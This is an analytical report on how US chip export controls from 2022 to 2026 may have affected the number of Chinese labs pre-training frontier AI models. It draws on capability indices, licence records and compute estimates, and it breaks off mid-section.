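# US chip export controls and the number of Chinese frontier AI developers

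## The export controls and the question of how many labs

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's purchases of the chips used to train and run advanced artificial intelligence, and of the machines used to make those chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules and decides on licences. It has revised the rules several times, mostly to tighten them, though it partly loosened them in January 2026. BIS gives military reasons for the controls. Its first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), cites nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles, intelligence work and surveillance. BIS did not set out to change how many Chinese companies build their own AI models, but the controls may have done so, and it is not obvious whether they raised or lowered the number.

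The unit to count is the frontier lineage, a succession of models whose base models one organisation pre-trains itself and keeps within a stated distance of the world's best. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, and it produces a base model from raw data. A company that adapts another organisation's base model has no lineage of its own, even if it sells a good product.

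There are two opposing hypotheses about how the controls affect the number of labs. Under the concentration hypothesis, the controls reduce it. Chips become scarce and go to firms with cash, connections or data centres abroad, and the smaller labs give up pre-training. The well-placed firms are mostly the platform companies (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu), large internet firms with their own clouds and cash flow. Under the substitution hypothesis, the controls eventually increase the number of labs. Chinese buyers who cannot get chips from Nvidia, the American market leader, buy Huawei's Ascend or another Chinese product. Their spending funds better chips and larger factories, until China has a supply of its own that can support more labs than licensed imports would have. The two hypotheses could be right about different years, or both could be mostly wrong if labs drop out for reasons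 that have little to do with chips, such as running out of money.

Several estimates in AI risk forecasting depend on this number. The simplest is the chance that at least one developer causes a serious accident through carelessness. If each of n developers has an independent 5 per cent chance of causing one over some period, that chance is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 14 per cent for three developers and 40 per cent for ten. In practice the chances aren't independent, because labs copy each other's methods and therefore each other's mistakes, so the risk probably rises more slowly with the number of developers, but it still rises. A lab with nine rivals close behind also has a harder time justifying a three-month delay for safety tests than a lab with one. And if Washington and Beijing ever agree to inspect large training runs, three Chinese developers will be easier to inspect than twelve.

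Having fewer labs is not necessarily safer, though. Each surviving lab would have more computing power and might reach dangerous capabilities sooner, and the Chinese state could more easily direct or merge them. The number of labs alone does not determine whether the controls made AI safer, but a forecaster who gets that number wrong will also misjudge racing and inspections.

### What the rules measure

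An accelerator is a chip built for AI calculations, and Nvidia's H100 is the standard example. A language model consists mainly of billions of parameters, which are numbers stored in large tables. Running the model means multiplying these tables by other tables, and an accelerator has thousands of small arithmetic units that do the multiplications in parallel. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit next to these units to supply the numbers quickly, since the units are idle until the numbers arrive.

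In pre-training, software feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction with the real continuation, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It does this over trillions of words. US officials later used a training run of 10²⁶ operations to mark out the most advanced models. A run of that size would take one H100 about 4,000 years at 40 per cent of its top speed, or 50,000 H100s a month.

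Labs spread a training run over many thousands of chips. Each chip holds part of the model or works on part of the data, and the chips must combine their results before each new step can begin. If the links between them are slow, expensive chips sit idle. A warehouse of unconnected H100s cannot train a frontier model, which is why the first US rule covered the speed of the links as well as the speed of calculation.

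For calculation, the rules use a quantity now called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits that the chip uses for each number it multiplies. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to multiply. On most accelerators, halving the bit length doubles the speed, so speed multiplied by bit length stays about the same and a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting one format over another. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security, a chip reaches a limit of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16.

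The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying that by the bit length, 8, gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high with sparsity, a technique that skips zeros, but the rule counts only the figure without it. Otherwise, the rule uses the highest peak speed in the manufacturer's brochure, which is faster than any real training run achieves.

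Analysts add up a mixed stock of chips by converting it into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same combined peak speed. The table converts the Nvidia chips that matter here, using TPP and Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip | TPP | H100e | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | US treatment of sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 0.32 | 600 | about 2,000 | Closed from October 2022 |
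| A800 | 4,992 | 0.32 | 400 | about 2,000 | Open until the October 2023 rule |
| H100 | 15,832 | 1 | 900 | 3,350 | Closed from October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 1 | 400 | 3,350 | Open until the October 2023 rule |
| H20 | 2,368 | 0.15 | 900 | 4,000 | Open until April 2025, then under licence |
| H200 | 15,832 | 1 | 900 | 4,800 | Closed at first, case by case from January 2026 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 2.3 | 1,800 | about 8,000 | Closed |

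### October 2022 and October 2023: the chips

The US government imposed the first restrictions by letter, notifying Nvidia and its competitor AMD of limits on their exports in late August 2022, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). The general rule followed on 7 October. It covered any chip with both a transfer rate to other chips of 600 gigabytes per second or more and a product of speed and bit length of 4,800 or more. The A100 only just meets both thresholds, which can hardly be a coincidence, and the H100 far exceeds them. Exporters could still apply for a licence, but BIS would start from a presumption of denial.

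The rule also covered chips made outside the United States if the factory or the design depended on certain American technology and the chip was going to China. Without that clause the rule would have had almost no effect, because TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes Nvidia's chips. The clause also prevented Chinese companies from having TSMC make their own accelerators for the Chinese market if the designs exceeded the limits, though this effect attracted less notice.

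Nvidia could still sell China any chip that did not meet both conditions. It cut the A100's link speed to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the chip in China as the A800, then did the same to the H100 and called the result the H800. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, estimates that the H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before the US blocked it. It says the Chinese lab DeepSeek used mostly H800s and a later legal chip, the H20, to train V3 and R1, the models that startled American policymakers in early 2025. "Chip ban" is a misleading name for the controls in that period, because a Chinese lab with money could buy the H800, which calculates just as fast as the H100 but has slower links.

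The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the link condition. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence however slow its connections, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. To prevent sellers from supplying many small chips in place of one large one, BIS also added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 needed a licence if its performance density was 5.92 or more. In an intermediate band below these thresholds, some exports could go ahead after the seller had notified BIS. The revision also extended the controls to more countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever their offices were.

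Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, to stay under the revised limits. Its TPP is 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the intermediate band began, and its performance density is about 2.9, below the relevant threshold of 3.2. Nvidia gave the H20 the full link speed of 900 gigabytes per second because the rules no longer limited it. It also gave the chip faster memory than the H100 has, since memory speed had never been restricted.

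That last choice mattered a good deal because memory often limits the speed of inference, the step in which a finished model answers a question. The chip has to fetch parameters from memory for every word it produces. The Institute for Progress puts the H20 about 20 per cent ahead of the H100 at inference, although the H20's peak arithmetic speed is less than a sixth of the H100's. Inference is now also part of training, because labs have models generate practice material and long chains of attempted solutions and then train on the results. Any total in H100-equivalents undervalues a stock of H20s for this kind of work, but is about right for plain pre-training.

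### The machines and the memory

The second half of the October 2022 document covered factories. BIS controlled exports of certain advanced chipmaking machines. It also required a licence to send any item under US export jurisdiction to a Chinese plant making advanced chips. For logic chips, which perform calculations, "advanced" meant the 16- or 14-nanometre manufacturing generation or newer, and two kinds of memory had separate thresholds. American citizens and companies needed a licence even to support such a plant, so engineers who serviced the machines had to stop work. In 2023 BIS moved these controls into a separate rule.

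Controls on chips and controls on chipmaking machines affect the number of Chinese labs differently. Blocking chip sales leaves the labs short of compute and shifts their orders to Chinese chipmakers, while blocking machine sales makes it harder for those chipmakers to fill the orders. Chip controls alone would be close to an industrial policy for Huawei. With both in force, the substitution hypothesis holds only if Chinese chip factories expand despite the machine controls.

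High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a component, but the limit on it belongs with the equipment controls because it restricts the production of Chinese accelerators. In December 2024 BIS widened the equipment controls and began requiring a licence for HBM sold separately if a stack moved more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which every stack then in production did. The limit did not cover HBM already installed in a legal accelerator, so an H20 could still go to China with its memory attached, while Huawei could no longer buy similar memory for an Ascend. The limit also came late. The Institute for Progress notes that the plan leaked nearly six months ahead, and that Huawei used the time to stockpile about a year's supply.

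### 2025: a rule that never applied, and a ban that lasted three months

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued two more measures, one of which tightened the checks that contract chipmakers must run on their customers. Huawei had used shell companies to obtain chip dies (the bare pieces of silicon that go into a finished processor) from TSMC, more than two million of them according to the Institute for Progress.

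The other was the AI Diffusion Rule, which let close allies buy chips freely, capped the total for most other countries, and kept China and other embargoed countries shut out. It also put export controls on the parameters of the most advanced unpublished models, starting at 10²⁶ training operations. The rule was meant to stop Chinese firms from getting around the chip controls through third countries, either by resale or by remote use of data centres. It didn't add to the chips already barred from sale to China. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it, which left those routes as they were.

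The H20 was the more immediate problem. In early 2025 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had more than $16 billion of H20s on order, about 1.3 million chips. That is roughly 195,000 H100-equivalents by peak speed, and far more for inference. The Institute for Progress argued that BIS could stop the shipment without a new rule. The 2022 rule already barred the sale of chips for a "supercomputer" in China, which it defined as a system with 100 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second) at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. By the institute's calculation, about 2,700 H20s reach that limit. To stay legal, the three buyers would have had to spread their order over some 500 separate data centres, which was unlikely.

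In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence, citing the risk that the chip could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July it assured Nvidia that it would grant the licences, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales to China. The published performance thresholds had not changed. From then on, what a Chinese lab could legally buy depended less on those thresholds than on what the administration was willing to license that month, which made it hard to plan a two-year pre-training programme.

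### January 2026: the H200 licences

After a summit with Xi Jinping in late 2025, President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Applications now got case-by-case review if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 passes easily. AMD's MI325X passes narrowly, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of about 6,000. The rule names both chips as examples. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both limits, so applications to export it still faced a presumption of denial.

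The new ceiling was more than four times the old limit of 4,800, and it came with a list of conditions:

- Total shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of what its maker had shipped to customers in the United States.
- The exporter had to certify that no American order would wait longer as a result, and that no factory capacity would move away from American customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test a sample of every shipment.
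- The buyer had to screen its own cloud customers, and the application had to list remote users from China and several other countries.

Because of the testing requirement, Taiwanese-made chips passed through the United States, where the government collected a 25 per cent tariff on them. It seems odd that a Chinese company could apply for H200s for a data centre in Shanghai, while an application for its data centre in Malaysia still faced a presumption of denial.

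The paperwork seems easier for a company with a large cloud business and a compliance department than for a lab of two hundred researchers, and the publicly known licences fit that guess. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) breaks down part of the total. ByteDance and Tencent, counting subsidiaries, are each listed for 150,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, Alibaba for 75,000 and Baidu for 43,000. The short-video company Kuaishou and the ride-hailing company DiDi are each listed for 75,000, and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. None of these is a start-up whose main business is training models. But these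 buyers account for only about 572,000 of the chips, so a start-up could be among the rest, and start-ups can also rent chips from the platform companies' clouds.

A licence also does not mean that chips have been delivered. The records, dated 11 May 2026, are marked "Approved, not shipped". In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Shipments then rose for one quarter. In the three months to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. That was about 2 per cent of Nvidia's reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter.

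Nvidia's sales of Hopper chips to China may have ended permanently in November 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China", according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that Beijing had been restricting H200 imports for its own reasons, and that Washington had issued new export rules the day before Kress's announcement. Kress did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent.

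## Counting China's frontier developers, 2022 to 2026

China has many companies that sell AI models. Only some of them train their own, and fewer still train models close to the world's best. To count as a frontier developer, an organisation has to pass three tests:

1. It pre-trains its own base models.
2. It has released a new base model in the past year.
3. On the day of its release, its highest-scoring model was no more than twelve months behind the world's best on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

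A stricter version of test 3 allows only six months.

One company can release many models, so a count of models doesn't show how many developers there are. Alibaba has nine entries for 2026 in Epoch's table. Models are easier to count, though, and many people count them instead. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index lists 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones, according to Caixin Global (2026). Ishtiaque (2026), in *DeepSeek and Xiaomi Lead China's AI Push With 16 New Models*, counted 16 new Chinese models in September 2026 alone.

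The first test excludes models that a company builds on another firm's weights (the parameters of a finished model). *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that developers have made over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. If derivatives counted, almost anyone with a good engineer and a few rented chips could pass the test. DeepSeek passes because it built R1 on its own V3 model. Luong lists R1 as built on Qwen and Meta's Llama, but that is true only of R1's small offshoots. A lab also passes if it pre-trains its own model and then trains it on a stronger model's answers.

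The second test needs care because a new name doesn't always mean a new base model. DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 scored much higher than the original, but the company had changed only the later stages of training.

### Measuring the distance

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one capability score per model. The method comes from the statistics of school exams. Epoch assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

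expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If C equals D, the model should score 50 per cent. Epoch fits all these numbers together, so two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as each took at least four. The scale itself is arbitrary. Epoch set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

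The gap in months is the time between a model's release and the date when the world's best model had the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, scores 157.3 in Epoch AI's table. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex set a world record of 156.2 on 5 February 2026, and GPT-5.4 Pro raised it to 158.6 on 5 March. The record therefore passed Kimi K3's score between those dates, so Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, got the same range from a preliminary score. In the counts below, a lab is within a limit only if its whole range is.

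Since September 2024 the record score has risen by about 14 points a year. Individual scores are uncertain: Epoch's 90 per cent interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, a range equal to about four months of progress at that rate. A lab measured at 5.8 months behind could therefore easily be more than six months behind. A twelve-month limit makes misclassification less likely, though not for every lab.

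### Before ChatGPT

At least three Chinese organisations were training large language models before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai, then called Zhipu, in 2019, and it began releasing its GLM models in March 2021, according to CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Huawei published PanGu-α, with 200 billion parameters, in April 2021, and Baidu followed in December with ERNIE 3.0 Titan, with 260 billion. Both were larger than OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

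Epoch's scores begin in 2023, so the third test can't be applied to these models. A large parameter count is poor evidence of quality. The evidence shows only that China had several labs with pre-training experience when the chip controls began.

### Mid-2024: many labs, none at the frontier

By mid-2024 the field was crowded. Investors and the press called six start-ups the "six tigers": Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot, Baichuan, StepFun and 01.AI. DeepSeek, an offshoot of a quantitative trading firm, was less well known. According to Artificial Analysis' *State of AI* (2025), a benchmarking company's survey of China, Moonshot, 01.AI, Baichuan, StepFun and DeepSeek all started between March and May 2023, while Zhipu and MiniMax are older.

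Five of China's seven best-known AI start-ups appeared about half a year after the first chip controls. The controls did not stop new labs from forming, at least while Nvidia could still legally sell the A800 and H800 in China.

Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei had their own models too. So did some smaller companies, such as iFlytek (voice recognition), Kunlun Tech (internet services) and Qihoo 360 (security). That makes at least fifteen model makers, and there were certainly others.

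No Chinese developer was within twelve months of the world's best. The top Chinese scores in Epoch's table at that point were 125.3 for Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, from June 2024, and 124.6 for DeepSeek-V2, from May. OpenAI's GPT-4 had reached 126.2 in March 2023, so Alibaba was at least 14.8 months behind and DeepSeek at least 13.8.

This count of zero is a little strict, because GPT-4 was an unusually large jump and its score has a wide margin of error. Epoch also fits a straight line through the successive records, and Alibaba and DeepSeek were 10 to 11 months behind that line. The count for mid-2024 is therefore zero or two, depending on the method, but zero under both methods if the cutoff is six months.

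It would also have been hard to guess which labs would last. 01.AI's Yi-34B had the highest score of any Chinese model in Epoch's table at the end of 2023, but 01.AI later dropped out. In 2024 Baichuan, StepFun and Zhipu each released a model that Artificial Analysis plots among China's best.

### Early 2025: after DeepSeek R1

Alibaba was the first Chinese developer to get within a year of the frontier on Epoch's scores. Its Qwen2.5-72B, released in September 2024, was 3.0 to 4.2 months behind. DeepSeek followed in December with V3. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before it answers. R1 was 1.1 to 4.3 months behind.

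Epoch had scored few other Chinese labs by then, so the rest of the count relies on Artificial Analysis, which publishes its own Intelligence Index. In May 2025 the best score for each Chinese lab was:

| Lab | Score | Lab | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 68 | Zhipu | 56 |
| Alibaba | 62 | StepFun | 55* |
| ByteDance | 62* | Baichuan | 52* |
| Baidu | 60* | MiniMax | 40 |
| Tencent | 59* | 01.AI | 37* |
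| Moonshot | 58* | | |

OpenAI's o4-mini scored 70. The many scores marked with asterisks are estimates that Artificial Analysis based partly on the companies' own claims.

DeepSeek's V3 can serve as a marker for converting these scores into months behind the frontier. It scored 46 on this index, and on Epoch's it beat the world record of June 2024. A lab that scored above 46 by May 2025 was therefore probably less than a year behind. Nine labs did, all except MiniMax and 01.AI.

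The six-month count is much less certain, at between one and six labs. DeepSeek qualifies with R1. By May, ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Moonshot had come close to R1's January score of 60 or beaten it, so they may also have been within six months.

### Late 2026

The table covers fifteen organisations. A dash means the size is unconfirmed. For the firms from ByteDance to Huawei, the table shows the last general-purpose model that Artificial Analysis listed in its 2025 survey, and several of these firms have very probably released something newer.

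| Organisation | Base model | Parameters | Released | Months behind at release | Within twelve months? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 | Yes |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | – | August 2026 | 4.9–5.8 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | September 2026 | 6.2–8.0 (V4 Pro, August) | Yes |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | – | June 2026 | 6.9–8.3 | Yes |
| MiniMax | M3 | 428 billion | June 2026 | 9.8–11.7 | Yes |
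| Xiaomi | MiMo V2.5 Pro | – | April 2026 | about 5–6 (estimate) | Yes |
| Meituan | LongCat-2.0 | 1.6 trillion | by July 2026 | about 5 (press report) | Yes |
| ByteDance | Doubao 1.5 Pro | – | by May 2025 | – | Probably |
| Tencent | Hunyuan TurboS | – | by May 2025 | – | Probably |
| Baidu | ERNIE 4.5 | – | by May 2025 | – | Unclear |
| StepFun | Step-2 | 1 trillion | by May 2025 | – | Unclear |
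| Huawei | Pangu Ultra MoE | 718 billion | by May 2025 | – | Unclear |
| Xiaohongshu | dots.llm1 | 142 billion | June 2025 | – | Unclear |
| Baichuan | M1 | – | January 2025 | – | No |
| 01.AI | Yi-Lightning | – | October 2024 | – | No |

The first five have Epoch scores from 2026, so they are the best-supported part of the count. The figure for M3's size is less well supported, because it comes from an unsigned compilation, *Chinese Frontier Model Benchmarks (Jun 2026)* (2026).

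The phone maker Xiaomi has no Epoch score, but Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put its MiMo V2.5 Pro level with Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 in April. Both had 54 points, six fewer than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch's scores place Kimi K2.6 about 5 to 6 months behind, so Xiaomi was probably about as far behind. A year earlier, Xiaomi's best-known model was MiMo-7B, a small reasoning model.

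LongCat-2.0, from the food-delivery company Meituan, matched OpenAI and Anthropic models from February 2026, according to *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026). A magazine's summary is weaker evidence than an index score, but Meituan could be well over five months behind and still be within twelve. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) also mentions an earlier Meituan model with 560 billion parameters, and says it is more common in China for companies outside the AI industry to build fairly good language models from scratch.

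ByteDance is almost certainly a frontier developer too. It was level with Alibaba in the 2025 survey, and Wu and colleagues list it among six of the most notable Chinese AI companies in June 2026. The case for Tencent is a little weaker. Gordon reports that in July 2026 one of its models was among the most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, but cheap models can be popular without being especially capable.

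That leaves Baidu, StepFun, Huawei and the social-media company Xiaohongshu. All have pre-trained their own models, but their 2025 releases are now too old to pass the second test, and it isn't clear whether anything newer would pass the third. The count at twelve months is therefore at least seven, probably nine, and at most thirteen of these fifteen.

With a six-month cutoff, only Moonshot and Alibaba clearly qualify. DeepSeek's V4 Pro missed it by about a week even at the favourable end of its range, but the company has since released V4.1 Flash. Peng (2026) reports in *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation* that V4.1 Flash narrowly beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then two months old, on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding and similar tasks. Adding DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Meituan would bring the six-month count to five. But measured against Epoch's trend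 line, Alibaba is 6.5 months behind, which leaves only Moonshot within six months.

A lab can also cross the six-month limit between two releases. In April 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 was 4.6 to 6.0 months behind, just within the limit. GLM-5.2, released in June, scored higher but was 6.9 to 8.3 months behind, because it still hadn't caught up with Google's Gemini 3 Pro from the previous November. This change is not a good reason to conclude that China lost a frontier lab between April and June.

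All these gaps are measured on the day of release, and a lab's gap grows by a month for every month in which it releases nothing better. MiniMax's M3 was 10 to 12 months behind on 1 June, at least 12 months behind by early August, and 16 to 18 months behind by early December. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was about 13 to 14 months behind by then. Both labs stay in the count because only the gap on the day of release matters for the third test.

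### How far China is behind

The most capable model in the world has been American throughout this period. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

Estimates of the lag in 2026 range from about six weeks to about eight months, and much of the spread comes from the choice of benchmarks. scaling01 puts Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis' index. More than half of that index's weight goes to agent tasks and short coding problems. Labs can easily measure their progress on such tasks and train for them, so followers may catch up fastest on them. Kimi K3 did much worse on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where it still trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

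CAISI tested the April 2026 version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, two of which developers could not have trained on, and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. Epoch's scores put the same model 8.5 to 10.4 months behind. This suggests that CAISI did not overstate the gap, although it belongs to the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls and might want to show that they work.

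The gap is smaller in some dangerous skills. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as American models released 4 to 7 months earlier (reported in Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the leading closed ones.

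Newspapers often quote percentages instead. Bloomberg Intelligence found that after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, the best Chinese model was 3 per cent behind the best American one on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 15 per cent early in 2026. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026) reports the scores as 81.1 for DeepSeek and 83.4 for Anthropic. It is hard to infer a time lag from such percentages, because a gap on a test with a maximum score tends to shrink as all models approach the maximum. Only three of the top fifteen models on LiveBench were Chinese, according to the same article.

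The true gap may be larger than the index suggests, for two reasons. First, Epoch AI warns that developers of open-weight models may tune them to benchmarks more aggressively, and most Chinese labs publish their weights. Second, American labs hold some models back. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and scaling01 estimates its capability at 161 on Epoch's scale, well above Kimi K3's score in July.

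Neither problem is likely to change the twelve-month count much, except by adding or removing MiniMax. But a small correction could remove every lab from the six-month count.

### Who left and who arrived

The number of Chinese frontier developers rose steeply between mid-2024 and early 2025, and it has roughly held since then.

| Date | Labs with their own base models | Within twelve months | Within six months |
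|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | at least 3 | no scores | no scores |
| Mid-2024 | at least 15 | 0 (2 by trend line) | 0 |
| Early 2025 | at least 15 | about 9 | 1 to 6 |
| Late 2026 | at least 7 | 7 to 13, probably 9 or more | 2 to 5 |

Part of the apparent increase comes from better measurement. On Epoch's scores alone, the twelve-month count rises from two labs in early 2025 to five in 2026, but Epoch published its first scores for recent Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax models only after early 2025. Other observers also saw the field widen. In November 2025 CAISI wrote of "an increasing number" of Chinese companies at the domestic frontier, and in March 2026 Luong described a growing list of Chinese labs near the world's best.

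The first column is the hardest to fill in for 2026, because small developers can stop pre-training without telling anyone. The number may well have fallen. Someone who counts every company that once trained a language model could reasonably say that China's field has shrunk, though most of those companies were never near the frontier.

Two well-known firms have dropped out of the count. 01.AI gave up training very large models in early 2025 and worked with Alibaba on a joint laboratory. Its last major in-house model was Yi-Lightning, from October 2024, so under the one-year rule it dropped out in October 2025. Baichuan turned to medical AI. It pre-trained M1, released in January 2025, but built the next version, M2, on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, so it dropped out in January 2026. If models built on another developer's weights counted, Baichuan would still pass the first two tests.

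New frontier developers are easier to date by their scores than by their founding. On Epoch's index, Moonshot first came clearly within twelve months of the frontier in July 2025, with Kimi K2, and Z.ai and MiniMax followed in February 2026. Judging by the 2025 survey, Moonshot and Z.ai had probably reached that level earlier, which would make MiniMax the only real newcomer of the three. Xiaomi joined by April 2026 and Meituan by July.

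Xiaomi and Meituan have replaced Baichuan and 01.AI in the count, but they are a different kind of company. Baichuan and 01.AI were start-ups that relied on investors' money. Meituan and Xiaomi were worth about $110 billion and $165 billion in mid-2025, and both can pay for model training out of another business. The concentration hypothesis predicts both fewer labs and a shift towards rich, established firms. So far only the shift is visible, and a shortage of money would probably have caused much the same shift even if chips had been plentiful.

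## How China's limited chip supply is divided among its labs

The concentration hypothesis comes down to a division. Compute is the computing capacity available for training and running AI models. Suppose China has an amount C of it, a fraction f goes to frontier development, and a lab needs an amount T to stay competitive. The number of labs, N, then has an upper limit:

N ≤ fC / T

The export controls keep C below what Chinese companies would otherwise buy. T depends mostly on American labs, because competitors have to keep up with the models those labs train. If C grows more slowly than T, the limit falls, and the labs with the fewest chips either drop further behind or give up pre-training. A fall in f has the same effect, because chips in use serving customers can't train the next model.

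The formula assumes that every lab gets exactly T and that no chips go to waste. In practice, chips are in separate buildings and belong to particular companies, so the true number of labs will be lower. Which labs survive depends on which ones own chips or can rent them.

### How much compute China has

The most detailed estimates of C come from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a pair of articles in a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. The two writers worked separately and compared results only at the end. Both arrived at about 2.8 million H100e for roughly the start of 2026. The first writer counted chips:

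| Source of the chips | H100e | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chinese designs | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Rental in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The figures for smuggled and rented compute are the least reliable. News of a single smuggling plot raised the estimate of smuggled compute for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100 equivalents.

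ChinaTalk estimates how many chips China has acquired from the work they do. It estimates that chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other AI services in China need the equivalent of 237,000 H100 chips (H100e) running around the clock. If chips used for these services are busy 55 per cent of the time, China needs about 431,000 H100e to run them. Training needs another 128,000, for a total of about 558,000. ChinaTalk then assumes that only 20 per cent of the chips China has acquired are working at any given moment, because the rest are in transit, awaiting installation or idle between training runs. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives an estimated 2.8 million H100e acquired.

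That last step seems to count idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips that are idle for part of the day. If 20 per cent is the share of chips working at a given moment, then the number to divide by it is the 270,000 or so that are working, and the total falls to about 1.4 million. This makes the agreement between the two estimates less reassuring.

Other national totals are lower. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 1 million H100e out of 20 million. ChinaTalk's total would be about 14 per cent. Most of the difference arises because Epoch leaves out smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and every Chinese chipmaker except Huawei. For the categories Epoch counts, ChinaTalk's figures add up to about 1.16 million H100e, close to Epoch's figure.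 But ChinaTalk took many of those figures from Epoch, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

A Chinese government speech, cited by a ChinaTalk reader, put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That is about 800,000 H100e if the officials counted 8-bit operations and 1.6 million if they counted 16-bit ones.

To estimate how many labs China can support, the calculation below uses the broad total of 2.8 million, because labs can train on smuggled and rented chips as well as legal ones. That total may well be too high.

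### How many labs that could support

The obvious yardstick for T is the amount of compute American labs use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five of them had at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving their models. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million.

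Together these five labs used about 6.1 million H100e, or 30 per cent of the world's stock. If Chinese frontier labs get the same share of China's compute, they have 840,000 H100e in total (fC). The table also shows the result for a 50 per cent share.

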